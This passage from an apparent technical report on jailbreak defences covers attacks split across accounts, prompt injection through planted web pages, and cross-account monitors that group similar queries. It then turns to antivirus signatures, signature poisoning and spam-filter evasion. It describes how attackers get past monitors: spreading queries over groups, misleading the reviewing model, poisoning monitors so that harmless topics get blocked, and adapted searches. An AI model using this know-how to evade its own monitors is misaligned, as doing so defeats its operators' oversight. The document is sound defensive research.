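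The defender can still block some requests at random and accept the harm to honest users. Suppose that the attacker asks for a function once and ten honest users ask for the same function. Blocking all 11 requests stops the attack at the price of ten honest refusals. Blocking all of them half the time stops half of the attacks and costs five refusals on average. For many tasks, the lowest possible attack success rate is

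max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the average number of harmless requests blocked. D is the number that the defender would have to block to stop every task, choosing the function in each task that the fewest honest users want.

To measure this, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that models refuse, with a total of 365 functions, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. D was 1,998, so stopping every task would mean denying 17.5% of the harmless requests. They considered a defence usable only if it denied at most 1%. At that cap, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 94%.

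The defender does much better if honest users are recognisable. If the honest requests for a function keep coming from the same established accounts while the attacker uses new ones, the service can block new accounts and trust established ones. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every attack and denied 0.8% of the harmless requests, which is within the cap.

This compromise is no longer available once users can retry. With two attempts per function, the attack success rate in the same favourable arrangement rises from zero to 37%, and with 16 attempts to 92%. The service has to block every attempt to keep a function from the attacker. Honest newcomers also try again when blocked, so each uses up several refusals from the 1% allowance.

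Part of this rise comes from applying the cap to refused requests. By the researchers' formula, retries would make no difference if the cap applied to the share of honest tasks that never get an answer. A service that cares more about honest users who never get an answer than about the number of error messages is therefore somewhat better off than the 92% suggests. But it would still need to recognise each retry, and an attacker can change both the wording and the account.

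Attackers also learn from retries which wordings and accounts get through. If a task needs four functions and the best approach to each works half the time, an attacker who tries once at each completes the task 6% of the time, and one who tries five times at each completes it 88% of the time. An automated attacker that saw only whether each request was allowed reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach. The defender can't learn from blocks in the same way, because it can't tell whether a block stopped an attacker or an honest programmer.

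Sun and colleagues then tested eight practical defences and added a 0.5% cap on refusals of unrelated requests. On the main test, the best defence that met both caps still let 97.6% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. In a specially favourable setup, a simple word-pattern filter let only 8.75% of attacks succeed at first, but one retry raised that to 98.75%. By contrast, a defender who knew which accounts pooled their answers could have stopped every attack without refusing any harmless request.

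The tasks are artificial, and the result depends on how many honest users want the same functions. When there were only as many harmless requests as attack requests, one defence held the attack success rate to 40% at the first attempt, but the rate reached 84% by the fifth. The result also applies only to requests that are each permitted on their own. A search for a universal jailbreak may still be detectable, because it produces many flagged queries and a service may be able to group them by meaning.

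Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs information from outside its request records, such as reliable identity checks, or has to make new identities expensive. The price would have to be high, because an attacker who splits up a single task needs few accounts. Each of their tasks has two to six parts, and the attacker made at most five attempts at each part, so using a new account for every request would take at most 30 accounts, or $600 at $20 each. The same $20 price adds $667,000 to the search for a universal jailbreak.

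### Prompt injection arrives on the victim's account

User limits do even less against prompt injection, because each attempt comes from the account of a user whose assistant read the planted web page. In the cost formula, the victims pay for the queries and lose their accounts, while the attacker pays only to publish the page.

In the earlier example of 10,000 readings and about 20 successes, even if a filter flagged all the other 9,980 readings, a rule that suspends accounts after three flags would suspend no one, because each account has only one flag. A one-flag rule would suspend 9,980 victims but not the attacker. The three-flag rule could also suspend an innocent user on the third day if their assistant checks the same page every morning.

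Under its policy, Google can restrict the accounts of users who try to get round its protections, including by prompt injection. This can deter a user who types the attack into a chatbot, or an attacker who tests an injection on their own account, but not someone who puts the injection in a web page and has no account to restrict.

An operator can avoid punishing victims by recording where the offending text came from. Flags on text the user typed can count against the user, while flags on text from a web page, email or file can count against that source, whichever account opened it. Suppose a filter catches half of the readings of a malicious page, and the service blocks the page for everyone after three flags. If assistants read the page one after another, the service will block it after about six readings on average. At a 0.2% success rate per reading, the attacker can expect about 0.01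 successes, instead of the 20 expected from 10,000 readings without a block.

This works best for a public page that many assistants read. If an attacker emails each victim from a new address, no single source collects three flags, and a new address may cost even less than a new account.

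## Can a service spot a search by grouping similar queries from many accounts?

A service that can't tell which accounts belong together can still compare their queries. A search for a jailbreak often produces thousands of variations on one prompt, and a stateful monitor that pools queries from all accounts may recognise them as a group, as Blacklight did with near-identical images. In 2026 tests on text, this kind of monitoring stopped most existing automated searches, but it also blocked far more harmless queries than a filter alone. Attackers can also design searches that get past it.

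### How the monitor works

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed for attackers who split a computer intrusion into harmless-looking jobs and give each to a different account. The paper cites a real case in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets. Anthropic later reconstructed the operation from separate sessions, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time can't do.

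The monitor handles each new query in five steps.

1. A filter scores the query, together with the conversation so far, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
2. Another model turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The monitor compares this vector, e, with the centre of each existing group. The centre of group j, written c_j, is roughly the average of the vectors already in it, and the similarity is the product e · c_j. The query joins the most similar group, or starts a new one if no group is similar enough.
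4. The group stores the text and its score, leaving out exact duplicates.
5. If enough suspicion has built up, a reviewing model reads the query alongside the group's most suspicious earlier entries and decides whether to allow it.

The reviewing model runs when the new query looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse, or when the highest scores in the group add up to more than a set total. Suppose the filter refuses queries that score above 0.8, and a group needs a total of 2 for a review. Five accounts that each send a query scoring 0.4 would all pass the filter but together trigger a review. The reviewing model is instructed to treat similar hostile steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

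The monitor adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. It compares each new query only with the centres of groups of earlier queries, because comparing it with every earlier query would take longer as the record grew. With a million stored queries in 10,000 groups, it makes 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. The review is the slow step, but few queries need one.

### Attacks split across accounts

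To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a weak model plans an intrusion and gives disguised pieces of it to a stronger model. The weak model solved no hard security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them with the stronger model's help. A conventional filter caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

The researchers then hid the hostile conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, taken mainly from records of programming assistants and web chats.

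| Harmless conversations per hostile one | Defence | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Filter alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Filter and grouping | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Filter alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Filter and grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Filter and grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. By one measure, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, down from 37.2 with the filter alone.

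Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show a smaller advantage at 100 to one, but catching about 85% of attacks at that ratio meant refusing more harmless conversations, 4.3% compared with roughly 3% at ten to one.

Even the stricter setting wrongly refuses about 400 harmless conversations, or 1.47% of the 27,200 in a test with 100 harmless conversations for each of 272 hostile ones. An attack also counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so some of the caught attacks might still have succeeded.

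### Jailbreakers leave traces too

Six testers then made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of the monitor over two months, using 1,159 user names. They knew how the monitor worked and could see each query's score and group, which is much more information than a real attacker would have.

Brown and colleagues found that one attack could be spread across several neighbouring groups, which delayed the review. Ambiguous queries also stayed in the record too long and caused false positives. In response, they had the monitor consider several related groups at once and show the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

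In the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. Testers reused variants of the same prompt even when they switched user names, so the reviewing model could examine several versions together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. This supports pooling activity across accounts, since a monitor that only followed each conversation for longer would have missed most of the benefit.

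The testers also tried to mislead the reviewing model, and the monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard at disguise can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Stopping automated searches

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested the same idea against jailbreak searches. They built their own version of the monitor and attacked it with 35 harmful requests, most of them chosen because getting them past a filter takes a long search. The attacker could see only whether the defence blocked each query. The reviewing model judged a group once it held five different queries. If it found the group harmful, the monitor blocked every later query that joined that group.

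| Attack | Most queries per request | Success against the filter alone | Success with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary point search | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Separate prompts, with no learning between them | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

The boundary point search failed because it depends on small differences between queries that pass and queries that don't. The reviewing model flagged the search's query groups within a few queries, and after that the attacker received only blocks and learned nothing more. Opening new accounts wouldn't have helped, because the monitor ignores which account sent each query.

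The result for PAIR is less reliable. When other filters replaced the original, PAIR's success rate ranged from 7% to 13% on a smaller set of requests. A better-tuned version of PAIR reached about 26%, or 49% with ten times as many queries. Sabolić and colleagues then improved the filter's instructions, which cut the tuned version's success rate to 0% on 15 requests. The outcome therefore depends on the filter's quality as well as the grouping.

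When the researchers redesigned the attacks to evade this kind of monitor, the attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. Grouping still helps against people who run existing tools unchanged, but a service can't rely on it to stop a skilled attacker who has time to adapt.

### The price for harmless users

The defence blocked 3.5% of harmless queries with grouping, compared with 0.35% for the filter alone. On a service that handles ten million harmless queries a day, that would be 350,000 blocks instead of 35,000. The true rate could be higher, because Sabolić and colleagues removed borderline prompts from their harmless traffic. They left reducing the rate of wrongly blocked queries to future work.

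Blocking whole groups would do more harm if the blocks counted as flags against an account. Under the three-flag rule, a user who sent 100 harmless queries would have about a 0.6% chance of suspension with the filter alone, and 68% with grouping. Those figures assume that blocks fall at random, but grouped queries are usually about similar subjects. If the reviewing model wrongly rejects a group of chemistry questions, a student may have every version of a question blocked while most other users notice nothing. A service that blocks whole groups would therefore do better not to count these blocks against an account unless it has other evidence.

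Brown and colleagues' original design is more cautious because the reviewing model's decision applies only to the current query, not to the whole group. This should limit the effect of a single mistake, but it requires more reviews.

Permanent blocks also let an attacker deliberately get harmless topics blocked. In a test by Sabolić and colleagues, an attacker who controlled 250 queries, or 0.1% of all traffic, raised the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points. The attacker doesn't need a working jailbreak, and may want to make the service so annoying that the operator turns the monitor off. Blocks that expire, or that need a person's approval before they cover a busy topic, would make this attack less effective.

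Ordinary users also send similar queries without planning to, for example when hundreds of students ask about the same homework problem before a deadline. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used records of real chats to test detectors for groups of accounts that were copying a model. The best detectors found simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But harmless groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did.

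Khilar also found no usable detector when hostile accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported would be 2.4% of a service with a million active accounts, even if all were active at once. A jailbreak search may be easier to spot than copying, because its queries resemble each other more closely and many are openly harmful, but the service would still have to find a small group of accounts among a very large number.

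### Whose prompts does the service keep?

A monitor can only compare queries it still has, so this defence conflicts with promises to delete customers' data immediately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule, in effect since 9 June 2026, that prompts and answers on its most capable models are kept for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had an agreement to store nothing. The document gives Best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that shows up only when a service looks at many requests together.

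By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), acknowledged a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI, by contrast, lets approved customers keep their prompts and answers out of the API logs it stores by default for up to 30 days to detect abuse.

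*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a system for customers with zero data retention that looks for patterns across interactions, such as repeated probing of safeguards or coordination between accounts. The customer holds the data or its encryption keys, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which businesses can keep the logs in their cloud storage. Automated software scans a rolling window of traffic, and the customer's staff can investigate what it flags. This suits a bank when someone has stolen an employee's password. It would work badly if the attacker controlled the customer's account, because the alerts would go to the attacker.

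Separate storage could also make it harder to compare queries across accounts, which grouping depends on. If an attacker spreads a search evenly across accounts at ten businesses, each business's logs hold only a tenth of the queries. Neither company says in its announcement whether its software can compare queries held by different customers. Separate storage matters less for searches run through cheap consumer accounts, because these arrangements don't cover consumer plans. Anthropic already keeps consumer conversations, and Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention option doesn't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro users.

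A service could reduce the intrusion by storing less data. Sabolić and colleagues tested a second monitor whose reviewing model read only short summaries of the queries, and it also completely stopped the unmodified boundary point search. But the summaries still describe what people asked, and another model has to read the original text to write them.

The retention period could also depend on the threat. The boundary point search was detectable within a few queries, so one day of records would probably be enough to detect it if the attacker worked quickly. Keeping records for thirty days helps more against attackers who leave long gaps between queries, but the service would also have to hold a month of everyone else's conversations.

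### Trained models and other kinds of link

Sabolić and colleagues built their defence from general-purpose models with written instructions. They didn't test models trained for the task, which might make fewer mistakes. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that training helps, although it covers forbidden tasks split into permitted questions, not searches for a jailbreak.

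TwinGate uses a small model trained to give similar vectors to the pieces of one harmful task, even when the pieces seem unrelated. A question about overloaded circuits and another about old wiring might both be part of a plan for arson. The training also pushes harmless queries away from these groups. A second, unmodified model compares the ordinary meaning of queries. If a query nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision, so a popular harmless question doesn't become suspicious through repetition.

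TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful tasks, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless queries. Its false positive rate stayed at about 0.2% when the researchers simulated an attacker who tried to get harmless queries blocked and knew in advance what honest users would ask. This result is much better than the prompted monitor's, but the two teams used different traffic and attacks, so training may not account for all of the difference.

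The harmless queries in TwinGate's test may also have been too easy. Sun and colleagues' study of unlinkable accounts included honest users who wanted the same pieces of help as the attacker, and the defences that failed included adapted versions of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' monitor.

Memory is another constraint. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold six million queries for TwinGate, but responses slowed sharply at seven million. A service receiving ten million queries a day would reach six million in about 14 hours. When similar entries were merged, TwinGate worked nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic.

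Researchers have done less testing of monitors that combine query meaning with other links between accounts, such as payment details, network addresses or timing. Khilar's results suggest the combination could be powerful. When other evidence had already identified 30% of the accounts in a copying campaign, comparing their queries with everyone else's recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. That test used favourable settings and assumed the defender knew the campaign's size.

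Anthropic combined several such links when it traced the 24,000 accounts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, it also drew on reports from other companies, and the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. This was a real investigation, but its targets were copying a model rather than searching for a jailbreak.

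The tests of all these monitors used simulated or recorded traffic, with a far higher share of hostile activity than a large service would see. If an attacker spread 250,000 queries over a month on a service that handles ten million a day, there would be about 1,200 harmless queries for each hostile one. Brown and colleagues' largest test had 100 harmless conversations for each hostile one.

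## What did antivirus signatures achieve, and where did they fail?

A service that fails to detect a jailbreak search in progress can still record the resulting prompt and block later copies. Antivirus companies have used this method since the early days of computer viruses, so they have the longest experience with signature filters. Signatures stop exact copies of malware (malicious software) with few mistakes, using few resources. But they miss anything new, and malware authors learned to make each copy different.

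### How a signature works

A program file is a series of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. To make a byte signature, an analyst studies a captured virus sample and picks a run of bytes that every copy of the virus contains and ordinary files don't. The scanner searches each file for every run on its list.

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Fred Cohen, 1984) describes a toy signature check. Its example virus puts the line "1234567" at the start of each program it infects, so that it can skip programs it has already infected. A modified run command reads a program's first line and won't start the program if the line contains that mark. An attacker who knows about the check can defeat it by changing the mark to "123456".

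Longer signatures cause fewer false alarms. If bytes were random, a particular two-byte sequence would appear in about 1.5% of 1,000-byte files, while a particular eight-byte sequence would appear in about one in 18 trillion files of a million bytes. Real files are less varied because programs share a lot of standard code, so the analyst also has to test the signature on harmless files.

Signatures take little work because one analysis protects every customer and the scanner doesn't need to work out what a program does. A hash, which is a short code calculated from the whole file, takes even less. It almost never matches the wrong file, but changing a single bit of the malware produces a different hash.

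Defenders need a captured sample of malware before they can write a signature for it. Newsome, Karp and Song report in *Polygraph* (2005) that experts typically wrote signatures for worms (programs that spread across networks on their own) hours or days after the worms were released.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen also argued that no program can identify every virus without error. Suppose a program D could. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs if D classifies it as harmless, but not if D classifies it as a virus. D would misclassify this program either way.

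Selçuk, Orhan and Batur note in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that this argument has a small gap, because D could be right if D were itself a virus. Cohen later gave a more formal proof based on Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop (the halting problem).

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) explains why no virus detector can be perfect. Any program P can be modified so that its changes go to temporary files, which keeps it from infecting anything, and a virus runs when P finishes. The modified program spreads the virus only if P finishes, so a perfect detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

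Cohen believed that for any given virus, someone could build a scheme to detect it, even though no scheme could catch every virus. In 2000 Chess and White showed that the first claim is false, at least in theory. They described a virus with a replaceable part that spreads only if that part classifies it as harmless. For any detector a company builds, one version of the virus could contain that detector and do the opposite of what it predicts. Even analysts who had the virus and understood it completely couldn't write a detector for it that never made a mistake.

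These proofs rule out a perfect detector, but one can still be right about nearly every program that people use. Evans points out that any detector must make some errors, and that antivirus companies choose between annoying customers with false alarms and missing real viruses. If the malware's length is limited, perfect detection becomes possible in principle, although Selçuk and colleagues warn that the worst cases may take impractically long.

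Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concluded that the only provably safe policy was isolation, which few users would accept. In 1984 he had suggested a compromise of counting events that are rare in normal use and raising an alarm when the count passed a threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but the virus would then spread more slowly, which is the same compromise a rate limit offers.

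### How malware authors and antivirus companies responded to each other

Cohen's 1984 work included a virus that inserted random, useless statements into each new copy of itself. Malware authors developed this idea in stages, and each disguise left something for defenders to look for.

| Attacker's method | What still gives the malware away | Defender's response |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption: scramble the main code differently in each copy | The routine that unscrambles it | A signature for that routine |
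| Polymorphism: vary the unscrambling routine too | The main code, once unscrambled | Run the file in a simulated computer and inspect the result |
| Metamorphism: rewrite all the code in each copy | What the program does | Heuristics and behaviour monitoring |
| A different file for each victim | The file is new and rare | Cloud reputation |

PolyUnpack, a tool described by Selçuk and colleagues, lists the instructions in a file and then runs the program one step at a time. If the program reaches an instruction that wasn't in the file, it has unpacked hidden code, which an analyst can examine. Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos (2006), in *Network-level polymorphic shellcode detection using emulation*, applied the simulated-computer approach to attacks arriving over a network.

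Heuristics are rules that look for suspicious features instead of exact bytes. Selçuk and colleagues describe a prototype tool that searched programs for patterns such as a loop that decrypts code or a routine that sends mass email. It recognised all 14 variants of two email worms, Netsky and Bagle, but missed seven variants of a third worm because it couldn't handle part of Microsoft's Visual Basic software. In a test on harmless programs, it raised no false alarms but couldn't analyse 2.22% of them.

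Behaviour monitoring means watching a program while it runs and stopping it if it does something harmful. Evans sees no theoretical reason why this couldn't be perfect if someone could define harmful behaviour precisely. Such a definition is difficult to write, because a program that replaces advertisements on web pages could be malware or an ad blocker that the user wanted. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, a tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

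With cloud reputation, the scanner looks up on the antivirus company's servers how many other customers have a file and how long it has been around. The company can treat a file it has never seen as suspicious, but most rare files are harmless. Among files that appeared on only one machine, *Large scale identification of malicious singleton files* (2017) found 80 harmless files for every malicious one. A classifier that caught every malicious file in this group and wrongly blocked only 1% of the harmless ones would still block four harmless files for every five malicious ones.

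### Half a million new files a day

Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the company's products detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025, 7% more than a year earlier. CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026) gives a 2026 figure of 522,000 new malicious files a day. AV-TEST's *Malware* reports more than 450,000 a day, counting both malicious and unwanted programs.

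At 522,000 a day, about six new files appear every second. If an analyst needed ten minutes for each, an antivirus company would need nearly 11,000 analysts working eight-hour days. These totals largely measure how easily attackers can produce variations, rather than how many different programs they write, because two files that differ by one bit count as different files even if they do the same thing.

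AV-TEST adds that many samples are active only briefly, which makes late signatures less useful. If attackers use a sample at a steady rate for T hours and its signature arrives after d hours, the signature can block at most 1 − d/T of the uses. With a six-hour delay, the signature can block at most 99% of the uses of a sample that is active for a month, 50% for one active for 12 hours, and none for one that attackers replace within six hours.

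Products that combine several methods do much better than this suggests. In AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026), 12 products faced 334 malware samples and blocked an average of 100%, after rounding. AVLab credits web-layer protection with 84% and runtime defence with only 2%, so the malware rarely ran before it was blocked. The result doesn't show how well signatures would work alone, and malware already in circulation is an easier test than an attack written for one victim.

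### Can software write the signatures?

Researchers tried to shorten the delay by automating the analyst's work. Early systems, such as *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004), compared samples of suspicious network traffic and extracted a single run of bytes that the samples shared. A polymorphic worm defeats this method if its copies share no run long enough to be distinctive.

Newsome and colleagues' system, Polygraph, combines several short runs of bytes into one signature. A worm breaks into a server through a software flaw, and exploiting that flaw usually requires some of the worm's bytes to be fixed. For example, the worm may need a certain keyword to reach the faulty part of the server and a particular memory address to take control of it. The researchers examined more than 15 flaws and found that nearly all required some fixed bytes. A user or another program starts a virus, so it doesn't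 need to exploit a flaw, and its author can disguise every byte.

Polygraph was tested on a simulated worm that attacked the Apache web server and had random values in every byte that could vary. All the signatures below matched every later copy of the worm, but they differed greatly in how many of 125,301 ordinary requests they also matched.

| Signature | Ordinary requests wrongly matched |
|---|---|
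| Longest shared run of bytes | 92.5% |
| Best single run | 0.008%, or about 10 requests |
| All shared runs, in any order | 0.0024%, or about 3 requests |
| All shared runs, in a fixed order | 0.0008%, or about 1 request |

The longest shared run did so badly because it was part of the standard wording of web requests. Polygraph needed only three samples of the worm to find the right signature. With two, its signature included accidental similarities between the samples and missed every later copy.

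Polygraph ignores the disguised code and looks for what the flaw requires. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues studied the disguise, particularly the routines that unscramble an attack's code. They concluded that modelling the whole class of self-modifying code is probably intractable, so a defender could not expect to list every possible disguise. A particular tool could still leave recognisable traces. Newsome and colleagues generated 100 outputs with Clet, a disguise tool that attackers could download, and found some byte sequences that appeared in all of them.

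The approach also fails when a flaw doesn't require distinctive bytes. *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities* (Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues, 2007) points out that Polygraph and a later system, Hamsa, assume every flaw does. If an attack works because something is missing from a request, a signature that lists what must be present can't describe it.

### Poisoning the signature maker

A system that learns from captured attacks uses examples that the attacker wrote. The attacker can therefore poison the system by sending misleading examples so that it produces a bad signature.

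In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song showed how an attacker can repeatedly evade Polygraph, their own system for generating worm signatures. The attacker adds 400 useless markers to every copy of a worm. Polygraph finds the markers in all its samples and includes them in the signature, which matches only if every marker is present. The attacker then drops one marker, and the worm gets through until Polygraph captures a new copy and corrects the signature. The attacker can do this 400 times, dropping another marker each time.

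In another version, the attacker doesn't need to know when the signature changes. Each copy includes each of α markers with probability p. After the system has captured s samples, an average of αp^s markers have appeared in all of them by chance and entered the signature. A new copy contains all of those markers with probability p^(αp^s), so the share of copies that the signature misses is about

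1 − p^(αp^s).

If each copy includes each of 400 markers with probability 0.995, the signature misses 85% of copies after ten samples, 52% after 200 and 15% after 500. Without the markers, Polygraph needed only three samples.

Newsome and colleagues estimated how many computers a worm would infect out of a million vulnerable ones. They assumed the defender watched 1,000 internet addresses and could send new signatures to everyone instantly. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 computers, or about 0.5%, before a correct signature stopped it. A worm that dropped the markers one at a time infected 330,000, or 33%. Real updates would take longer to arrive, so the worm would infect even more computers.

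Polygraph can also make signatures that add up points for suspicious pieces instead of requiring all of them. Removing markers doesn't defeat these signatures. However, an attacker can borrow pieces from an uncommon type of harmless request and put a few in each copy of the worm. Harmless requests that contain all the borrowed pieces then score higher than the worm, so the operator has to either block those requests too or let the worm through. Sabolić and colleagues' attacker used a similar tactic to get harmless chatbot topics blocked.

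Better software can't remove the problem entirely. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves limits on how quickly any system that extracts patterns in this way can find a correct signature when an attacker is misleading it. Newsome and colleagues suggest using samples that the attacker didn't write, or analysing what each piece of an attack does before adding it to the signature. Both take more work, which reduces the advantage of automation.

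### Spam filters and good words

Spam is closer to a prompt than malware is, because its author only needs a reader to understand it. Many spam filters give each word a weight and add the weights up. If xᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 when it is absent, the filter blocks the message when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

exceeds a threshold. Words common in spam have positive weights, and words common in legitimate mail have negative ones. In a good-word attack, a spammer adds enough legitimate words to bring the total below the threshold, while leaving the sales pitch unchanged.

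Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested whether adding words to spam could get it past two kinds of filter. Without feedback, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages and see which passed needed only 30. The choice of words also matters. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) notes that adding random or common words didn't work against one of the filters.

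A spammer can learn which words help a message pass a filter of this kind from its verdicts alone. If a message is just over the threshold, adding one good word can make it pass. Testing 1,000 candidate words this way takes about 1,000 queries, and the spammer can reuse the good words in later messages.

In Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), the goal is to find the cheapest message that passes. If changing word i costs aᵢ and the original message is x*, the attacker wants to minimise

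a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + a₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|.

The researchers found methods for evading filters that add up word weights, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of words. If such a filter checks only whether each word is present, and all changes count equally, the method finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The filters that guard leading language models don't simply add up word weights, which is one reason an automated search against them took hundreds of thousands of queries.

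Spam filters are still useful despite these weaknesses. In October 2026 AV-TEST put worldwide email at 390 billion messages a day, nearly half of them spam. If filters caught 99% of about 190 billion spam messages, nearly two billion would still get through, but people would have about 188 billion fewer to delete.

### What is expensive for an attacker to change?

In 2013 the security expert David Bianco introduced the "pyramid of pain", which ranks the things a defender can block by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. Cisco (2020) describes the bottom level as trivial and the top as tough.

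| What the defender blocks | Difficulty for the attacker | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Trivial | Change one bit |
| Internet address | Easy | Use another address |
| Domain name | Simple | Register another name |
| Traces left on a computer or network | Annoying | Alter the program that leaves them |
| Tool | Challenging | Find or write another tool |
| Tactics and techniques | Tough | Learn another way to carry out the attack |

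Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, explain that detection nearer the top of the pyramid makes attackers work harder. It also takes more work from defenders. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* points out that hashes and internet addresses are easy to collect and put into security tools, while techniques are harder to identify and apply.

Byte signatures usually belong near the bottom of the pyramid, because an attacker can evade them without changing what the malware does. They can rank higher if they match something the attack needs, as Polygraph's do. Ordinary signatures failed as a complete defence because software can automatically make the changes needed to evade them. Newsome and colleagues called it trivial to make a worm polymorphic, since free tools were available. Writing such a tool is difficult but only has to be done once, and other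 attackers can then use it to produce thousands of variations with almost no effort.

Signatures nevertheless forced attackers to disguise their malware. Newsome and colleagues recall that spam often contained a plain sales pitch before automatic filters became common. In 2005 they described it as pure luck that worm writers hadn't yet adopted polymorphism, which virus writers used routinely. One signature can easily block a worm that doesn't change. An antivirus company would therefore be foolish to drop signatures, because they quickly remove old malware and leave fewer files for slower methods to examine. They protect much less well against an attacker with a good disguise tool.

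### Malware must run, but a prompt need only be understood

Signatures for prompts also arrive late and miss new versions, and prompts are even easier to disguise than malware. Changing the wrong byte may make malware crash, and a worm has to keep the bytes it needs to exploit its target's flaw. A jailbreaker can reword an entire prompt as long as the model still understands it, so there is no equivalent of the fixed bytes that Polygraph relies on. A filter has to recognise the prompt's meaning or technique, which is closer to the top of Bianco's pyramid.

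An operator of a language model has an advantage over an antivirus company because the model's answer shows what the prompt achieved. The operator can check that answer before the user sees it, whereas behaviour monitoring has to let malware start running first. The operator still has to define a harmful answer, which can be as difficult as defining harmful behaviour in a program.

The other advantage is that the operator can see the failed attempts of a jailbreaker who tests prompts on the target service. A malware author can buy the same scanner as the victim and test new versions offline, so the antivirus company learns nothing from the versions that fail.

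## Do filters built from past attacks stop rewritten ones?

A filter built from past jailbreaks reliably stops copies and often stops lightly altered versions. It does much worse against someone who keeps writing new prompts until one gets through. How much rewording it can handle depends on whether it matches exact text, a few words or meaning.

### Four kinds of prompt signature

The narrowest signature is an exact hash of the recorded prompt, which stops matching if one character changes. If an operator converts prompts to lowercase and removes punctuation before hashing them, changes to capitalization and punctuation no longer prevent a match, but changing one word still does.

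A pattern fixes some words and lets the others vary. For example, it might match any prompt that contains "pretend you are my" followed later by "recipe".

A closeness filter turns each recorded attack into a vector, as the grouping monitors do. It blocks a new prompt when the largest dot product between the prompt's vector e and any of the attack vectors a₁, …, aₙ exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more paraphrased attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts on the same subject.

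A retrained classifier is a filter model that the operator trains on recorded attacks and harmless prompts. It scores each new prompt instead of looking it up in a list of attacks. It can detect a technique that several attacks share, even when their subjects differ.

Suppose an operator wants to block the harmless sentence "Pretend you are my grandmother and read me her apple pie recipe."

| New prompt | Exact hash | Pattern | Closeness | Retrained classifier |
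|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| "Pretend you are my uncle and read me his plum cake recipe." | No match | Match | Likely | Likely |
| "Play my gran and tell me how she made apple pie." | No match | No match | Likely | Likely |
| "Write a scene in which an old baker teaches a boy to make pastry." | No match | No match | Doubtful | Possible |
| "How hot should the oven be for my grandmother's apple pie recipe?" | No match | No match | Possible false alarm | Less likely |

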